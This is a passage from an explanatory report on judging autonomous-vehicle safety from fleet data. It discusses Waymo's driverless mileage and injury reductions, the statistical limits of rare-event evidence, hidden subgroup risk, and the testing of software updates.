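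One death during the test raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The distance also depends on how much safer the cars are than human drivers. Confirming a death rate 20% below the human one takes about 22 billion miles, by the planning formula for a test that is fair to both sides, while confirming an 80% reduction takes about 800 million.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has made such distances realistic. It reports about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, about 51 million more than it reported through March. It also compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. By this measure, Waymo's cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, a 95% reduction, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had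 58. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the human figure is exact.

The results for pedestrians are similar. In a paper covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Quartz (2026), citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports a 93% reduction over more than 220 million miles.

### Whether good fleet results settle the matter

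One could argue that these results make the earlier questions about test images unnecessary. A fleet meets pedestrians in the proportions in which they occur on its routes, including kinds of people missing from the test images. Injuries are counted directly, so nobody needs to decide which missed detections are dangerous. The results also reflect the performance of the tracker, the other sensors and the brakes. If a car injures far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, its benchmark miss rate hardly matters to the people crossing the street.

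This argument is largely right for Waymo's service on the roads it has driven. The reduction is too large to be chance, and Waymo's figures are much better evidence about that service than any image test. The argument is weaker for other systems, places or people.

Fleet results measure the safety of the whole car. Waymo's cars combine cameras with lidar and radar, so a good record does not show that a camera detector of the same quality would be safe alone in another company's car. A company also cannot use injury data from public roads to justify its first drive on them. Werling and colleagues call reliance on such evidence the "approval trap", because a large fleet would need many years to collect it.

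A fleet's average injury rate, like a miss rate, can also hide a higher risk to one group. Suppose that human drivers would injure 1,000 pedestrians, ten of them wheelchair users, and that a fleet would injure only 70 over the same distance, 30 of them wheelchair users. The fleet would reduce total injuries by 93% but triple the risk to wheelchair users. Only separate figures for wheelchair users would show this.

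Moving to a new city raises the question of representativeness again. Atlanta accounts for only 8.6 million of Waymo's miles. If serious crashes were as common there as in Waymo's other areas, human drivers would be expected to have about two over that distance, with a 16% chance of having none. A perfect record in Atlanta alone would therefore not show that the cars are safer there. The argument has to rely on results from other cities and on the assumption that Atlanta's streets and pedestrians are similar enough. According to Quartz, analysts also caution that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped beforehand.

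Software updates also limit what mileage can show, because earlier versions drove most of the miles. Suppose a company with Waymo's mileage replaced its software every three months. Each version would drive about 51 million miles. A version that returned to the human rate of serious crashes would have about 11 over that distance, enough for engineers to notice. Deaths are too rare for this, since a version with the 2016 human death rate would have a 58% chance of causing none before it was replaced. To carry over evidence from earlier versions, engineers must show that the update has not made anything worse. A fixed set of test images is useful here, because they can run the old and new detectors on it within hours and examine every person whom only the new one misses.
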